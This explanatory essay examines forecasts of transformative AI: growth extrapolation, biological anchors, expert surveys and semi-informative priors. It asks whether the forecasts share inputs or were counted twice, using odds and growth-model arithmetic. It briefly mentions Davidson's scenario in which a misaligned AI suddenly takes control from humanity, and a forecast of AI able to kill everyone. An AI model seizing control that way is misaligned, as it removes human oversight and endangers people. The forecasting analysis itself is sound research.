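# Long-run economic growth and other forecasts of transformative AI: what they share and how to combine them

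## The four kinds of evidence and what it means for them to be independent

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody can measure directly how far off it is, so forecasters rely on indirect evidence, such as the history of economic growth, the price of computing, the opinions of researchers and the record of earlier inventions. Around 2020 and 2021, the staff of one organisation worked through all of these and produced a set of forecasts that seemed to support one another. That support is weaker if the forecasts partly rely on the same evidence.

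Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, began funding work on risks from AI around 2015 and 2016. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued in 2016 for a chance above 10% that transformative AI would arrive by 2036, according to Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*, which adds that the organisation has no institutional view on AI. Its researcher Tom Davidson explained in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) that a provisional date for transformative AI helps the organisation choose between causes. Karnofsky and some colleagues also suspected that this could be the most important century in history, but they could not state the argument precisely enough for an outside expert to refute it. So they wrote technical reports on its parts and paid for outside reviews of most of them.

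### The four forecasts

The growth extrapolation has the longest run of data. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) uses estimates of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In 1990 dollars, GWP rises from $1.6 billion, or four million people living on $400 a year each, to $73.6 trillion. The economy has tended to grow faster as it has become larger. Its growth rate rises roughly as a positive power of output, whereas in exponential growth the rate stays fixed. Any quantity that keeps growing this way explodes, meaning it reaches infinity on a definite date. On Roodman's fitted curve, GWP grows about sixtyfold each time the time left before that date shrinks tenfold. Roodman then added random shocks to the equation and, starting from 2019, calculated a median explosion year of 2047, give or take sixteen years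 at 95% confidence.

Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that some neglected factor would take over first, not as a forecast, and he points out that growth since 1990 has been slower and steadier than his model implies. The model still suggests explosive growth, meaning growth of GWP above 30% a year, ten times the recent pace. An economy growing at 30% doubles in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%. If the old pattern resumes, Roodman thinks AI is the most plausible channel.

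Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, started from the human brain. She supposed that a transformative model would perform about 10^16 arithmetic operations for each second of human-speed thought, ten times her central estimate for the brain, and then estimated how much computing it would take to train one. She used six biological comparisons because no single one settles that question. Epoch AI's guide to the model, *Grokking Bioanchors*, lists the median for each. The lowest, about 10^28 operations, is based on what a brain computes between birth and the age of 32. The highest, about 10^41, is based on everything nervous systems have computed since the first neurons evolved. Cotra weighted the six by judgement to get a probability distribution over the computing required. The model also projects how much of that computing an AI developer could afford as algorithms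 improve, computing gets cheaper and budgets grow. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is roughly the share of the distribution that a developer could afford by then. Cotra's median was 2052, and her probability by 2100 was about 78%.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, of whom 352 replied. The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as unaided machines that can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The averaged answers gave a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45. A smaller group was asked about machines able to take over every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same event, but their average reached 50% only after 122 years. In *Are we "trending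 toward" transformative AI?*, Karnofsky treats this gap as a sign that the respondents were not thinking very hard. He found the survey consistent with his own probabilities, "though potentially not very informative", and preferred the biological anchors.

The last of the four kinds of evidence leaves out nearly everything known about AI. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson estimates the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human for no more money. He imagines someone isolated since 1956, when AI became a field, who learns each year only how much time, labour and computing have gone into the attempt and that it has not yet succeeded. He treats each year as a trial, sets the first trial's chance of success based on comparable technologies, and lowers the chance as failures accumulate.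 If the chance was 1 in 300 in the first year, it is 1 in 365 after 65 failures, and the next sixteen years together give about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Trials can also be steps in the growth of the research workforce or of computing, and because both are growing fast, those versions give higher probabilities. His weighted central estimate is 8% by 2036, though other inputs he finds plausible give anything from 1% to 18%.

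### The figures side by side

Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* (2021) put the results in one table, along with some considerations that don't include dates. Its figures are below, with his own overall forecast in the last row.

| Line of evidence | By 2036 | Mid-century | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert survey | about 20% | about 50% by 2060 | about 70% |
| Biological anchors | over 10% | about 50% by 2055 | about 80% |
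| Semi-informative prior | 8% | 13% by 2060 | 20% |
| Growth extrapolation | no probability | explosive growth between 2043 and 2065 | no probability |
| Karnofsky overall | over 10% | about 50% by 2060 | about two thirds |

The survey and the biological anchors nearly coincide at mid-century, and the growth dates straddle the same decades. The semi-informative prior differs from the others, giving 20% by 2100, but Karnofsky used it, like the growth work, to judge how surprising an early date would be rather than to set the date. His own forecast is close to the first two rows. Davidson similarly called Cotra's probabilities broadly consistent with expert surveys and with plausible priors. The table can seem reassuring because the methods appear to have little in common, and none of them makes transformative AI this century look absurd.

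Expected dates have moved much earlier since these forecasts were made. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, argues that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible and places the dates now under discussion between the late 2020s and the 2040s. The 2021 forecasts are still worth auditing, partly because events have begun to test them. If one of their dates was wrong, we need to know which of the others relied on the same assumption.

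### Odds, likelihood ratios and double counting

We can use standard probability theory to see what double counting would do to such figures. A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before taking a given piece of evidence into account. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* gives the example of a founder who expects to build the next Google. Very few startups get anywhere near that, so the claim starts from a low probability, and facts about the particular company have to raise it.

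Odds are a probability in another form, the chance for a claim divided by the chance against it. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and 50% is odds of 1 to 1. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Updating is then a multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a resident of a small town thinks there is a 20% chance that the local factory will close. The morning paper then reports that it will, and the paper is four times as likely to print that story if the factory is going to close as if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 4, which raises the resident's odds of closure from 1:4 to 1:1, a probability of 50%. The evening paper carries the same story. If this second report also has a likelihood ratio of 4, the odds rise to 4:1 and the probability to 80%.

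Then the resident finds out that both reporters relied on the same clerk in the factory office, and that each prints whatever the clerk says. Once the morning paper had run the clerk's story, the evening paper would run it too, whether or not the factory was closing. The second story therefore has a ratio of 1, and the resident should still be at 50%. Moving to 80% was double counting, because both stories carried the same information.

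The second multiplication by 4 would have been right if the two stories had been conditionally independent, meaning that someone who already knew whether the factory was closing would learn nothing from one story about whether the other had appeared. In symbols, with H for the claim and E₁ and E₂ for the two pieces of evidence, P(E₂ | E₁, H) = P(E₂ | H), and the same equation has to hold when H is false. Because of the clerk, the two stories don't meet this condition. If the factory is staying open, a false story in the morning makes a false story in the evening almost certain.

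Most real cases are less clean. The correct multiplier for a second piece of evidence is always

P(E₂ | E₁, H) / P(E₂ | E₁, not H)

which equals the second story's ordinary ratio under conditional independence and 1 when the story is a pure copy. If the evening reporter had also telephoned the union, the multiplier might be 2, which would put the odds at 2 to 1 and the probability at 67%. Neither reporter needs to have read the other's work for any of this to happen. The overlap lies further back, and it can lie further back still, as when two reporters talk to two different clerks who have both seen the same mistaken memo. Asking the reporters whether they copied from each other would not uncover it.

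### Whether the forecasts would go wrong together

Two forecasts can agree without being dependent. Two good thermometers on the same wall almost always agree because both respond to the temperature, but they are independent as long as a fault in one makes a fault in the other no more likely. This independence is called "conditional" because it concerns whether errors tend to occur together once the truth is held fixed. Forecasts can also share an input, and any error in it, yet disagree because they differ in other ways. The semi-informative prior gives 20% by 2100 and the biological anchors give 80%, but they could still have an input in common.

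No one can work out the answer from the probabilities alone, either. If two residents both start at 20%, read one newspaper each and end at 50%, a visitor who hears only their conclusions can't tell whether to believe 50% or 80%. The right figure is 50% if both newspapers relied on the same informant and 80% if each had its own. Someone who reads Karnofsky's table without the reports behind it is in much the same position.

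A forecast made in 2020 cannot be a response to something that happens in 2050, in the way that a newspaper story is supposed to be a response to an event. It is evidence only to the extent that its method picks up facts that bear on when transformative AI will arrive. Its likelihood ratio is how much more likely the method would be to produce that forecast if transformative AI does arrive by 2050 than if it doesn't. We have to judge this ratio, because nobody has a track record of such forecasts from which to calculate it. The dependence between two forecasts must also be judged, though a close reading of their inputs can constrain that judgement.

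We can test for independence by supposing that one input is wrong and checking which forecasts change. If archaeologists halved their estimate of the world's population in 5000 BCE, Roodman's curve would change slightly, but the answers that Grace and colleagues collected would stay the same. A mistake about how far computing power limits progress in AI might affect more than one of the four.

At first look, the four lines of evidence seem fairly distinct, because they draw on different material: ancient economic output, brains and chip prices, opinions, and the history of inventions. Davidson meant his approach to be different. In *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, the post that introduced it, he writes that Cotra's framework draws heavily on evidence from AI research, and that his own ignores the field's achievements because it is useful to come at the problem "from multiple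 angles". The survey seems more separate still, because it came from outside Open Philanthropy and its respondents answered in 2016, years before the other three reports existed.

The first reason to doubt that the four lines of evidence are independent is that three of them came from colleagues at a single organisation. The people Davidson thanks for comments on the semi-informative priors report include Cotra, Roodman, Karnofsky and Katja Grace, the survey's first author. He also focused on 2036 partly so that readers could compare his result with the figure Karnofsky had published in 2016. These links don't prove that the reports share an input. A colleague's comments may well remove errors, and a common target year makes results comparable without making them alike. But several of the inputs are matters of judgement, such as the weights on Cotra's six comparisons or the chance of success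 Davidson assigns to the first year. People who discuss a question for years can come to share a judgement without copying each other's numbers, and an error in that judgement would then appear in more than one report.

To judge how independent the lines of evidence are, an auditor first has to check what each forecast is about, since two forecasts of different events can be consistent without confirming each other. The auditor then has to trace the inputs of each forecast, including any forecast of AI already inside the economic argument, and estimate how much they overlap. Choosing a formula for combining the numbers makes sense only after these steps. The auditor can then test how much the combined figure changes when the estimate of overlap changes.

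## Checking that the forecasts are about the same event and do the same job

### Five different events

The four forecasts are about four different events, and Karnofsky's overall forecast is about a fifth, which he calls PASTA, meaning AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. In a footnote to his table, Karnofsky concedes that he simplified by presenting the table's probabilities as a single set.

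| Forecast | Event | Must machines do physical work? | Must the economy already have changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | AI that would make the world economy grow ten times faster | Not necessarily | No, but it would if businesses used the AI wherever it paid |
| Semi-informative prior | Software that does virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, for no more money | No | No |
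| Expert survey | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers | Yes | No |
| Growth extrapolation | Gross world product growing by more than 30% a year, whatever the cause | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Karnofsky overall | AI that can automate research | As far as research needs it | No |

These events could come years apart. Suppose that in 2035 a company finishes software that meets the definition in Davidson's prior. Karnofsky's event will have happened by then too, because software that general could also do the work of researchers. But the survey's event won't have happened if no machine can fit a boiler, because the survey's question covered every task. Growth above 30% may come even later, because businesses first have to adopt the software, and the extra output requires new factories and power stations.

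Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) studies how quickly AI might go from useful to transformative. In its growth model, an unlimited supply of cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if physical equipment and technology stay as they are. A fourfold rise counts as explosive growth if it takes five years (32% a year) but not if it takes ten (15% a year). Equipment and technology would also improve, so output could rise further, but the result shows how far software could advance before the economic figures reflect it. Davidson calls those figures lagging indicators. In his most extreme case, regulation keeps AI almost entirely out of the economy until a misaligned system, one pursuing goals its makers did not intend, suddenly takes control from humanity.

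Growth could also take off before the event in Davidson's prior. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Cotra said that several specialised models might together transform the economy before anyone could train a single model to do it. She also thought a transformative model could be somewhat less capable overall than a person. Growth could even take off without AI, and Davidson mentions radical biotechnology as another possible cause.

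If one event can't happen without another, it can't be the more probable of the two. Software that meets Davidson's definition would also meet Karnofsky's, so a 20% chance of the first by 2100 means at least a 20% chance of the second. Karnofsky reasons the same way in his footnote, where he writes that everything with a probability in his table is at least as capable as PASTA, so the table should, if anything, understate the chance of PASTA. That is right for the prior and the survey, but less clear for the biological anchors, because a model slightly below human level might speed up growth by automating a great deal of ordinary work without being able to run a research programme.

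In 2022, two writers on AI forecasting drew opposite conclusions from the same forecasting site, Metaculus, because they were relying on questions about different events. Holden Karnofsky wrote in an email to the economist Tyler Cowen that Metaculus forecasts pointed to transformative AI this century. Cowen published the email on Marginal Revolution as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022). Matthew Barnett objected that his own Metaculus question on transformative AI, which depended on economic growth, had a median later than 2100. Karnofsky replied in *Replies to Ancient Tweets*, on his blog Cold Takes, that he had meant two other Metaculus questions, about artificial general intelligence. He thought those were more relevant because growth figures might leave out digital economies, or people might deliberately hold back growth to buy time for safety work. He added that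 the forecast on Barnett's question was volatile and had since moved to just before 2100.

Similar dates can also hide a disagreement. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports a debate between Barnett and Ege Erdil, both of the research group Epoch AI, about when US economic growth will pass 5% a year. Barnett's median was 2035 to 2040 and Erdil's was 2055 to 2060. Erdil's date is close to Cotra's 2052, but hers is for a world economy growing at 20% or 30% a year. If the world economy grew that fast, the US economy would almost certainly be growing at more than 5%, so Erdil must expect Cotra's event no earlier than his own, and probably later.

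### What the growth definition ties together

Cotra told Filan that she defined transformative AI by its effect because that captures what a grantmaker cares about and avoids arguments over whether the AI is a single program or has feelings. She agreed that the definition has a drawback, since it doesn't describe any particular machine. Her model therefore estimates the date of something more concrete, when a developer could afford the computing to train one transformative model. She gave reasons why transformative AI might arrive later, such as a shortage of training data or suitable training environments.

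Other forecasters also seem to have seen a gap between affordable computing and transformative AI. In the XPT, a forecasting tournament on existential risks, participants estimated some of the quantities that go into Cotra's model. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, putting those estimates into the model gives earlier dates for transformative AI than the participants themselves expected. This is consistent with their thinking that affordable computing isn't enough, though they may have distrusted the model for other reasons.

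Taken literally, the definition itself creates a link between AI and growth. If transformative AI arrives and businesses use it wherever it is profitable, growth reaches 20% to 30% a year, and at 20% the world economy doubles in under four years. A forecast of about 3% growth until 2100 therefore implies that transformative AI will not be in widespread use this century. Davidson makes this argument in his growth report, where he says that good reasons to expect 3% growth until 2100 would rule out explosive growth, "and so rule out TAI being developed this century". If transformative AI were instead defined as software with certain abilities, steady growth would not rule it out, because the software could exist while regulation or a lack of equipment held the economy back.

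Steady growth would count against transformative AI by definition, but explosive growth would not count for it in the same way, because the growth might have another cause.

There is also a belief hidden between the date Cotra calculates and the event she names. A trained model of roughly human ability is transformative in her sense only if it really would make the economy grow ten times faster. Cotra told Filan that she and her colleagues believed a virtual human worker would do this. As a formula:

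P(growth speeds up tenfold because of AI) = P(capable AI arrives) × P(tenfold growth, given capable AI)

If the first probability on the right is 80% and the second is 60%, the answer is 48%. Cotra's figure of about 80% by 2100 is a probability of tenfold growth only if the second probability is close to 1. Much of Davidson's report argues that advanced AI would cause explosive growth. Those arguments support an assumption already built into Cotra's 80%, so they are a reason to trust that figure more but not to raise it.

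### Whether the 2020 forecast still stands

People disputed this gap between ability and growth publicly in December 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a long-standing critic of the biological anchors, published *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025). He accused Open Philanthropy of letting bad forecasts control its funding. His main example was Cotra's report, which he described as putting the median date for artificial general intelligence thirty years away. One commenter replied that the report was about transformative AI, defined as a tenfold acceleration in growth. The commenter still thought a median of about 2050 was reasonable for that event, put their own at about 2045, and did not think anything had falsified the report.

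In the LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's post, another commenter converted the forecast in the opposite direction, guessing that a median of 2050 for transformative AI would have meant about 2056 for AI able to kill everyone and then run the economy by itself. They therefore weren't sure that Cotra's dates had aged worse than Yudkowsky's, since he had made an even-odds bet in 2017 that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030. Yudkowsky answered that saying "I don't know" is better than saying many wrong things. Astral Codex Ten, like Yudkowsky, treats the forecast as a date for general AI.

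The defence is correct about the forecast's literal wording. The world economy is not growing at 20% a year, 2050 is a long way off, and nothing an AI does in a laboratory could refute a forecast about growth. But the defence doesn't justify the reasoning that produced the date. Cotra's model estimates when the computing needed to train a transformative model will become affordable, and Astral Codex Ten attributes its error mainly to algorithms improving much faster than she assumed. Correcting that assumption makes the model's date earlier, whatever the event is called. The model also doesn't include a long delay between training and growth. Cotra told Filan that a transformative model dropped into the world would double the economy within a couple of years. If a model that meets her requirements for being transformative exists in 2030 and growth takes off only in 2050, her date would turn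 out right because of a twenty-year delay that she had not predicted.

Someone can reasonably believe in such a delay, as Erdil's dates suggest, but it is a new forecast with its own reasons, and the biological anchors shouldn't be counted as evidence for it.

### Four jobs a forecast can do

Two forecasts of the same event can still play different parts in an argument. A forecast may supply the starting probability, as the semi-informative prior was built to do. The lower that probability, the stronger the later evidence has to be. Moving from Davidson's 20% by 2100 (odds of 1 to 4) to Karnofsky's two thirds (odds of 2 to 1) takes evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 8. The ratio needed may be lower, because PASTA is at least as likely as the event Davidson was estimating. This is what Karnofsky means when he writes that Davidson's report leaves no enormous burden of proof. He contrasts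 it with the much lower starting probability for a different claim, that this is the most important century in history. Human history spans somewhere between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries, so the chance for any one of them is at most 1 in 1,000, and reaching even 15% from there takes a likelihood ratio of about 176.

A forecast can also be evidence that moves the starting probability. Karnofsky's table lists only the survey and the biological anchors as probability estimates. Even so, the role of the biological anchors isn't completely settled, because in the Cold Takes post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* he values Cotra's method for setting limits on the plausible dates rather than for choosing one.

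Growth and the semi-informative prior both come under the table's other heading, "Angles on the burden of proof", along with the most-important-century argument and the history of hype about AI. Karnofsky's post on the burden of proof responds to the common reaction that a claim is too wild to accept. He thinks people who react this way usually have in mind some simple comparison that makes the claim look very unlikely, and he takes the comparisons one at a time. The objection from growth is that the world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, whereas PASTA might mean 100% a year or more. If that were coming, growth ought to be speeding up by now, but in the richest countries it is stagnating. Karnofsky finds this reasonable and says it makes him especially sceptical of dates up to 2036. He replies that growth has mostly accelerated over the much longer run, so the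 last two centuries could be a blip. He says he is offering Roodman's projection "more as a perspective on the 'burden of proof' than as a mainline forecast".

Davidson describes a similar purpose for his growth report. He thought Cotra's probabilities were high for such an extraordinary claim, and he wanted to know whether economics gave strong reasons to dismiss them. There was serious evidence against them. Income per person in the leading economies had grown at a steady rate of about 2% a year for 150 years. In the most thorough survey of growth experts he could find, every respondent thought it 90% likely that average growth per person would stay below 5% a year until 2100. Davidson discounted the survey somewhat because the organisers had shown the experts only twentieth-century growth rates and hadn't mentioned AI. He concluded that economics gives no good reason to dismiss transformative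 AI this century, and also that stagnation is highly plausible.

His report also contains a conditional claim. In many standard growth models, output grows explosively if machines can replace workers very effectively, because more output pays for more machines, which produce still more output, without the human population having to grow. Even if this claim is well supported, it doesn't tell us when such machines will exist. Davidson also gives a probability of explosive growth, but that depends on a forecast of AI. A single report can thus contain several kinds of claim, and a citation of "the growth report" is ambiguous unless it names the one it means.

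### Whether anyone counted growth twice

On the more favourable reading, nobody counted growth as further support for the forecasts. Karnofsky used it to address who bears the burden of proof, Davidson said he was testing an objection, and neither derived a date for AI from the growth curve. Karnofsky's numbers fit this reading, since his probability for 2100 is slightly below both the survey's and the biological anchors'. If he had counted growth as further support, we would expect his probability to be higher than theirs. He may have lowered it for other reasons, hiding such an addition, but nothing in the published figures suggests this.

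The less favourable reading is based on how the argument comes across. Karnofsky introduces his table as a summary of "multiple angles" and says his conclusion rests on reports that approach the question from different angles. In the burden-of-proof post, he also says that Roodman's dates are not far from what his own probabilities suggest. This agreement matters if Roodman's work is used as a forecast, but Karnofsky doesn't need it to answer an objection.

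In his email to Cowen, Karnofsky lists the biological anchors, the surveys and Metaculus, then adds that naive extrapolations of growth imply a singularity, or at least a new kind of growth, this century. He then turns to "other angles" that are about rebutting a giant burden of proof, and gives the semi-informative prior as an example. The email therefore groups growth with the forecasts, whereas his table grouped it with the rebuttals. He concludes that he can't see how anyone gets below a one-in-three chance of transformative AI this century, and says his thinking rests on "numerous angles". One in three is well below his own estimate, and he later described the email as deliberately shortened and simplified, which is a fair excuse for a loose list. But many readers will meet the argument only in a short form like this one, and they would naturally count growth as another reason to believe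 the date.

### Why answering an objection can't raise the original figure

An invented likelihood ratio shows how much evidence from economic growth could change a forecast. A reader who accepts Cotra's 80% probability of transformative AI by 2100 starts with odds of 4 to 1. An economist then points to the long record of steady growth, and the reader decides that this record is eight times as likely without transformative AI this century as with it. That likelihood ratio of 1/8 lowers the odds to 1 to 2 and the probability to 33%.

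The reader then learns about the longer history, in which growth kept accelerating. If this persuades them that the growth record as a whole is just as likely in either world, the ratio should have been 1, so the odds return to 4 to 1 and the probability to 80%. If it persuades them only partly, and they settle on a ratio of 1/2, the probability is 67%. A reply can't raise the probability above 80%, because it can at most cancel the deduction. A reader who never made the deduction should therefore leave their probability unchanged.

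To go above 80%, the reader would have to claim that the whole growth record, including the steady part, is more likely if transformative AI is coming than if it isn't. If the record were twice as likely, the odds would double to 8 to 1 and the probability would rise to 89%. Someone could try to defend that claim, but Davidson's conclusion that explosive growth and stagnation are both plausible doesn't establish it. The steady growth and the earlier acceleration belong to one record, so they should get a single likelihood ratio. Using the acceleration to cancel the objection from steady growth and then again as new support would count it twice.

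A reply to an objection can properly make someone more confident than they were. Suppose the reader has heard the objection but hasn't looked into it, and thinks it equally likely to be sound or worthless. Their probability should then be about 57%, halfway between 33% (if it is sound) and 80% (if it is worthless). When they find that the objection fails, they should rise to 80% but no higher, because that is the figure the other evidence already supported. Something like this may explain Karnofsky's remark that, after examining the many angles, he believes the most-important-century hypothesis "more strongly than before".

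### A checklist for events and roles

An auditor can do most of this work by writing down a few things about each forecast before comparing any dates:

- the event, in terms that people could observe, and whether it concerns what AI can do, how widely people use it or how fast the economy grows;
- any stand-in that the forecaster dated instead, such as affordable computing, and the belief that connects it to the event;
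- whether the event includes, or is included in, the event of the forecast next to it, and if neither, a rough guess at the gap in years;
- the role of each separate claim: a starting probability, evidence that moves it, a reply to an objection, or a conditional claim;
- for a reply, the size of the deduction that it cancels, and whether the person using it ever made that deduction.

The role a piece of evidence plays tends to change when someone summarises a long argument. One sign is a source first cited to answer sceptics and later listed as a reason for a date. Another is a conditional claim restated without its condition, so that "AI of this kind would cause explosive growth" becomes "economics predicts explosive growth". A starting probability may also be counted at the end as one more estimate that agrees with the rest, although the other estimates were supposed to update it. The clearest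 sign is a probability that is higher after an objection and its reply than it was before anyone raised the objection.

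## Which claims about economic growth already contain a forecast of AI

People who cite economic growth as evidence about AI may mean any of three claims. Roodman fitted a curve to twelve thousand years of economic output and extended it into the future. Davidson and others argue that if AI could replace workers, growth would become explosive. Davidson also estimated the chance of explosive growth this century at about 30%. These claims are easy to confuse because they all concern growth of around 30% a year and circulated among the same few people, but their inputs are very different. Roodman used no information about AI, the second claim assumes that AI able to replace workers arrives, and Davidson calculated his 30% probability mostly from forecasts of AI, especially the biological anchors.

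### How the growth curve reaches infinity

The curve comes from a single equation, which Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, traces to a 1960 study of world population by Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues. Without the random shocks and a small constant that Roodman adds, it is

growth rate = s × Y^B

where Y is GWP, s sets the overall speed, and B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. If B were zero, growth would be exponential. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, the growth rate doubles each time the economy becomes about three and a half times as large.

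If an economy's growth rate doubled each time the economy became three and a half times as large, it would become infinitely large in a finite time. If the first such increase took 100 years, the next would take 50, the one after that 25, and so on, so infinitely many increases would fit within 200 years.

The equation also has some support in economic theory. Roodman gives the example of an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double all four. Twice as many workers, factories and skills double the output, and better technology doubles it again, to 4, because everyone can use the same idea at once. Reinvestment is also four times as large, so in the next generation each input rises by four units instead of one, from 2 to 6. Tripling the inputs raises output ninefold, to 36. Standard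 models avoid this acceleration by assuming that technology and population grow at fixed rates regardless of output, whereas Roodman let output affect both.

Real history also includes plagues and collapses, so his model has random shocks at every moment. He ran it forward from 10,000 BCE to generate alternative histories. In one of them the economy takes off by 3000 BCE, and in others it still hasn't by 5000 CE. The median year of explosion is 1527 for histories that start in 10,000 BCE and 2047 for those that start from the real economy of 2019. He had hoped the shocks would make the infinity avoidable, but starting from 2019, the chance that the economy never explodes is only about 1 in 10^69.

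Discussions of the model also quote the year 2043. Both 2043 and 2047 come from the 2020 model. According to Davidson, 2043 is its median for the first year of growth above 30%, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065. The 2047 date is later because the curve reaches infinity a few years after it passes 30%.

None of the inputs to Roodman's curve concern AI. Before 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so the older GWP figures are mostly estimates of population, which historians have pieced together from sources such as Chinese and Roman censuses. Those estimates may be badly wrong, but an error in them would affect only the curve, not the other three forecasts. Likewise, Roodman's dates would not change if Cotra had misjudged the cost of computing, or if every researcher in the survey had given a different answer. Roodman brings in AI only afterwards, when he considers what could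 cause such growth. Among the claims about growth, the curve therefore has the best case for being separate evidence.

### Why the curve can't date AI

Independent evidence can still be uninformative. Davidson's main objection to using the curve as a forecast is that the curve relies on more output leading to more people. For most of history, better harvests supported a larger population, more people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output again. From about 1880, people in developed countries began having fewer children as they grew richer, a change known as the demographic transition. Extra output then made people richer instead of increasing the population, which broke the loop. Growth in the leading economies stopped accelerating at around the same time.

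Another possible explanation for why growth stopped accelerating is that research became harder. Davidson concluded that this probably wasn't the main cause, though he thinks it's reasonable to be unsure. In several growth models, growth would have kept accelerating through the twentieth century if population had kept responding to output, even though new ideas were getting harder to find. In the same models, the demographic transition would have stopped the acceleration even if research had stayed much easier.

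AI might repair the loop, because a richer economy could build more AI workers even if it didn't raise more children. But the curve describes how the economy behaves while the loop is working, and the growth record before 1880 doesn't show when AI will be able to replace workers. Anyone using the curve to date explosive growth therefore needs a separate forecast of when that will happen.

The 1960 study by von Foerster and his colleagues fitted the same equation to two thousand years of population figures and predicted an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026. Roodman thinks they chose the date as a joke. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. The equation had described the past well, but people's decisions about children changed the relationship it described.

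The curve also starts from the wrong place. Davidson noticed that the model's median prediction for growth in 2020 was 7%, even though it had the data up to 2019. The equation shows why. With Roodman's fitted value for s, which is 0.00015 when GWP is in billions of dollars, the growth rate for an economy of $73.6 trillion is

0.00015 × 73,600^0.55 ≈ 7.1%

World output had actually grown by about 3.65% a year over the previous two decades, and income per person in the leading economies by about 2%. The model calculates the growth rate from the size of the economy alone, without directly accounting for recent growth. In effect, it assumes that part of the coming acceleration has already happened.

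This matters a great deal for the date. Solving the equation for the time left before infinity gives

years left = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

so halving the starting growth rate doubles the wait. The table compares this formula, which ignores random shocks, with the dates Davidson found when he slowed the full model down.

| Growth rate at the start | Years to infinity, by the formula | Davidson's median date for 30% growth |
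|---|---|---|
| 7%, as fitted | 26 | 2043 |
| About 3.5%, like recent world growth | 52 | 2070 |
| 2%, like income per person in leading economies | 91 | about 2110 |

In the middle case, Davidson found a 10% chance of explosive growth by 2056 and a 90% chance by 2136. He also built a variant that starts from recent growth and draws later changes in the growth rate from the historical record. It gave a similar median and a wider range, and giving less weight to the oldest data could delay the date by up to another twenty years. He doesn't claim that the slower versions are better, because recent growth may have been unusually low. Still, one debatable choice about the starting point can move the date by almost seventy years.

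The correction uses only economic data, so the curve is still as independent of AI forecasts as it was before. But the correction removes much of the agreement between the growth dates and the other dates in Karnofsky's table. That agreement depended partly on a curve that started out growing about twice as fast as the real economy.

Researchers also dispute whether growth has followed a smooth curve. Roodman tested his model by fitting it to the data up to a given date and then predicting the next figure. World output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. Three results like this in a row suggest that the Industrial Revolution was a break from the earlier pattern of growth. If growth rises in occasional jumps, the timing of earlier jumps is a poor guide to when the next one will come.

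On the other side, Davidson cites work by the economist Michael Kremer on five regions that had been cut off from one another. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE, as we would expect if more people produce more ideas. Five regions is a small sample, but the result doesn't depend on guesses about ancient output. Davidson concludes that the loop probably mattered a lot and that important one-off changes also happened.

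The curve probably shouldn't move someone's date for transformative AI much. The data end in 2019, and their shape comes mostly from growth before 1900. They would probably look about the same whether transformative AI arrived by 2050, later or never, so the likelihood ratio should be close to 1. The long acceleration does give some reason to think that the economy could grow far faster if labour became easy to multiply, but that supports the conditional claim about AI, not any particular date.

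### What AI able to replace workers would do to growth

The argument for the conditional claim is that AI that can replace workers would restore the broken loop. More ideas would lead to more output, more output would pay for more AI systems, and the AI systems would produce more ideas. Davidson argues that growth sped up the last time labour responded to output in this way, so we should expect it to speed up again.

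The argument can be made more precise, and Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, do so with a simple model. Output is A × K^β, where A is the level of technology and K is capital, which now includes AI workers. The exponent β says how much output rises when the economy has more capital and the same technology. If β is 1, doubling all the machines and AI workers doubles output. The economy can also invest in research, but new ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Let r be the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research effort is 1% higher. Growth then keeps accelerating if

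β + r > 1

The estimate of r used for the United States is about 0.32, from a well-known study of falling research productivity. So growth would accelerate if β were above 0.68, even if research got no easier. At 0.68, doubling capital would raise output by only about 60%, for example because land or materials were scarce.

Erdil and Besiroglu also work out what would happen with no new ideas at all. In that version, growth can still exceed 30% a year if AI workers are cheap enough to multiply quickly. The condition is

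cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × (savings rate)^(10/7)

The cost per worker is estimated at about $15,000, based on the price of machine-learning hardware and an estimate that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. At that cost, the condition holds if the economy saves at least 20% of its output. Western countries have often saved that much, and several East Asian countries have saved much more.

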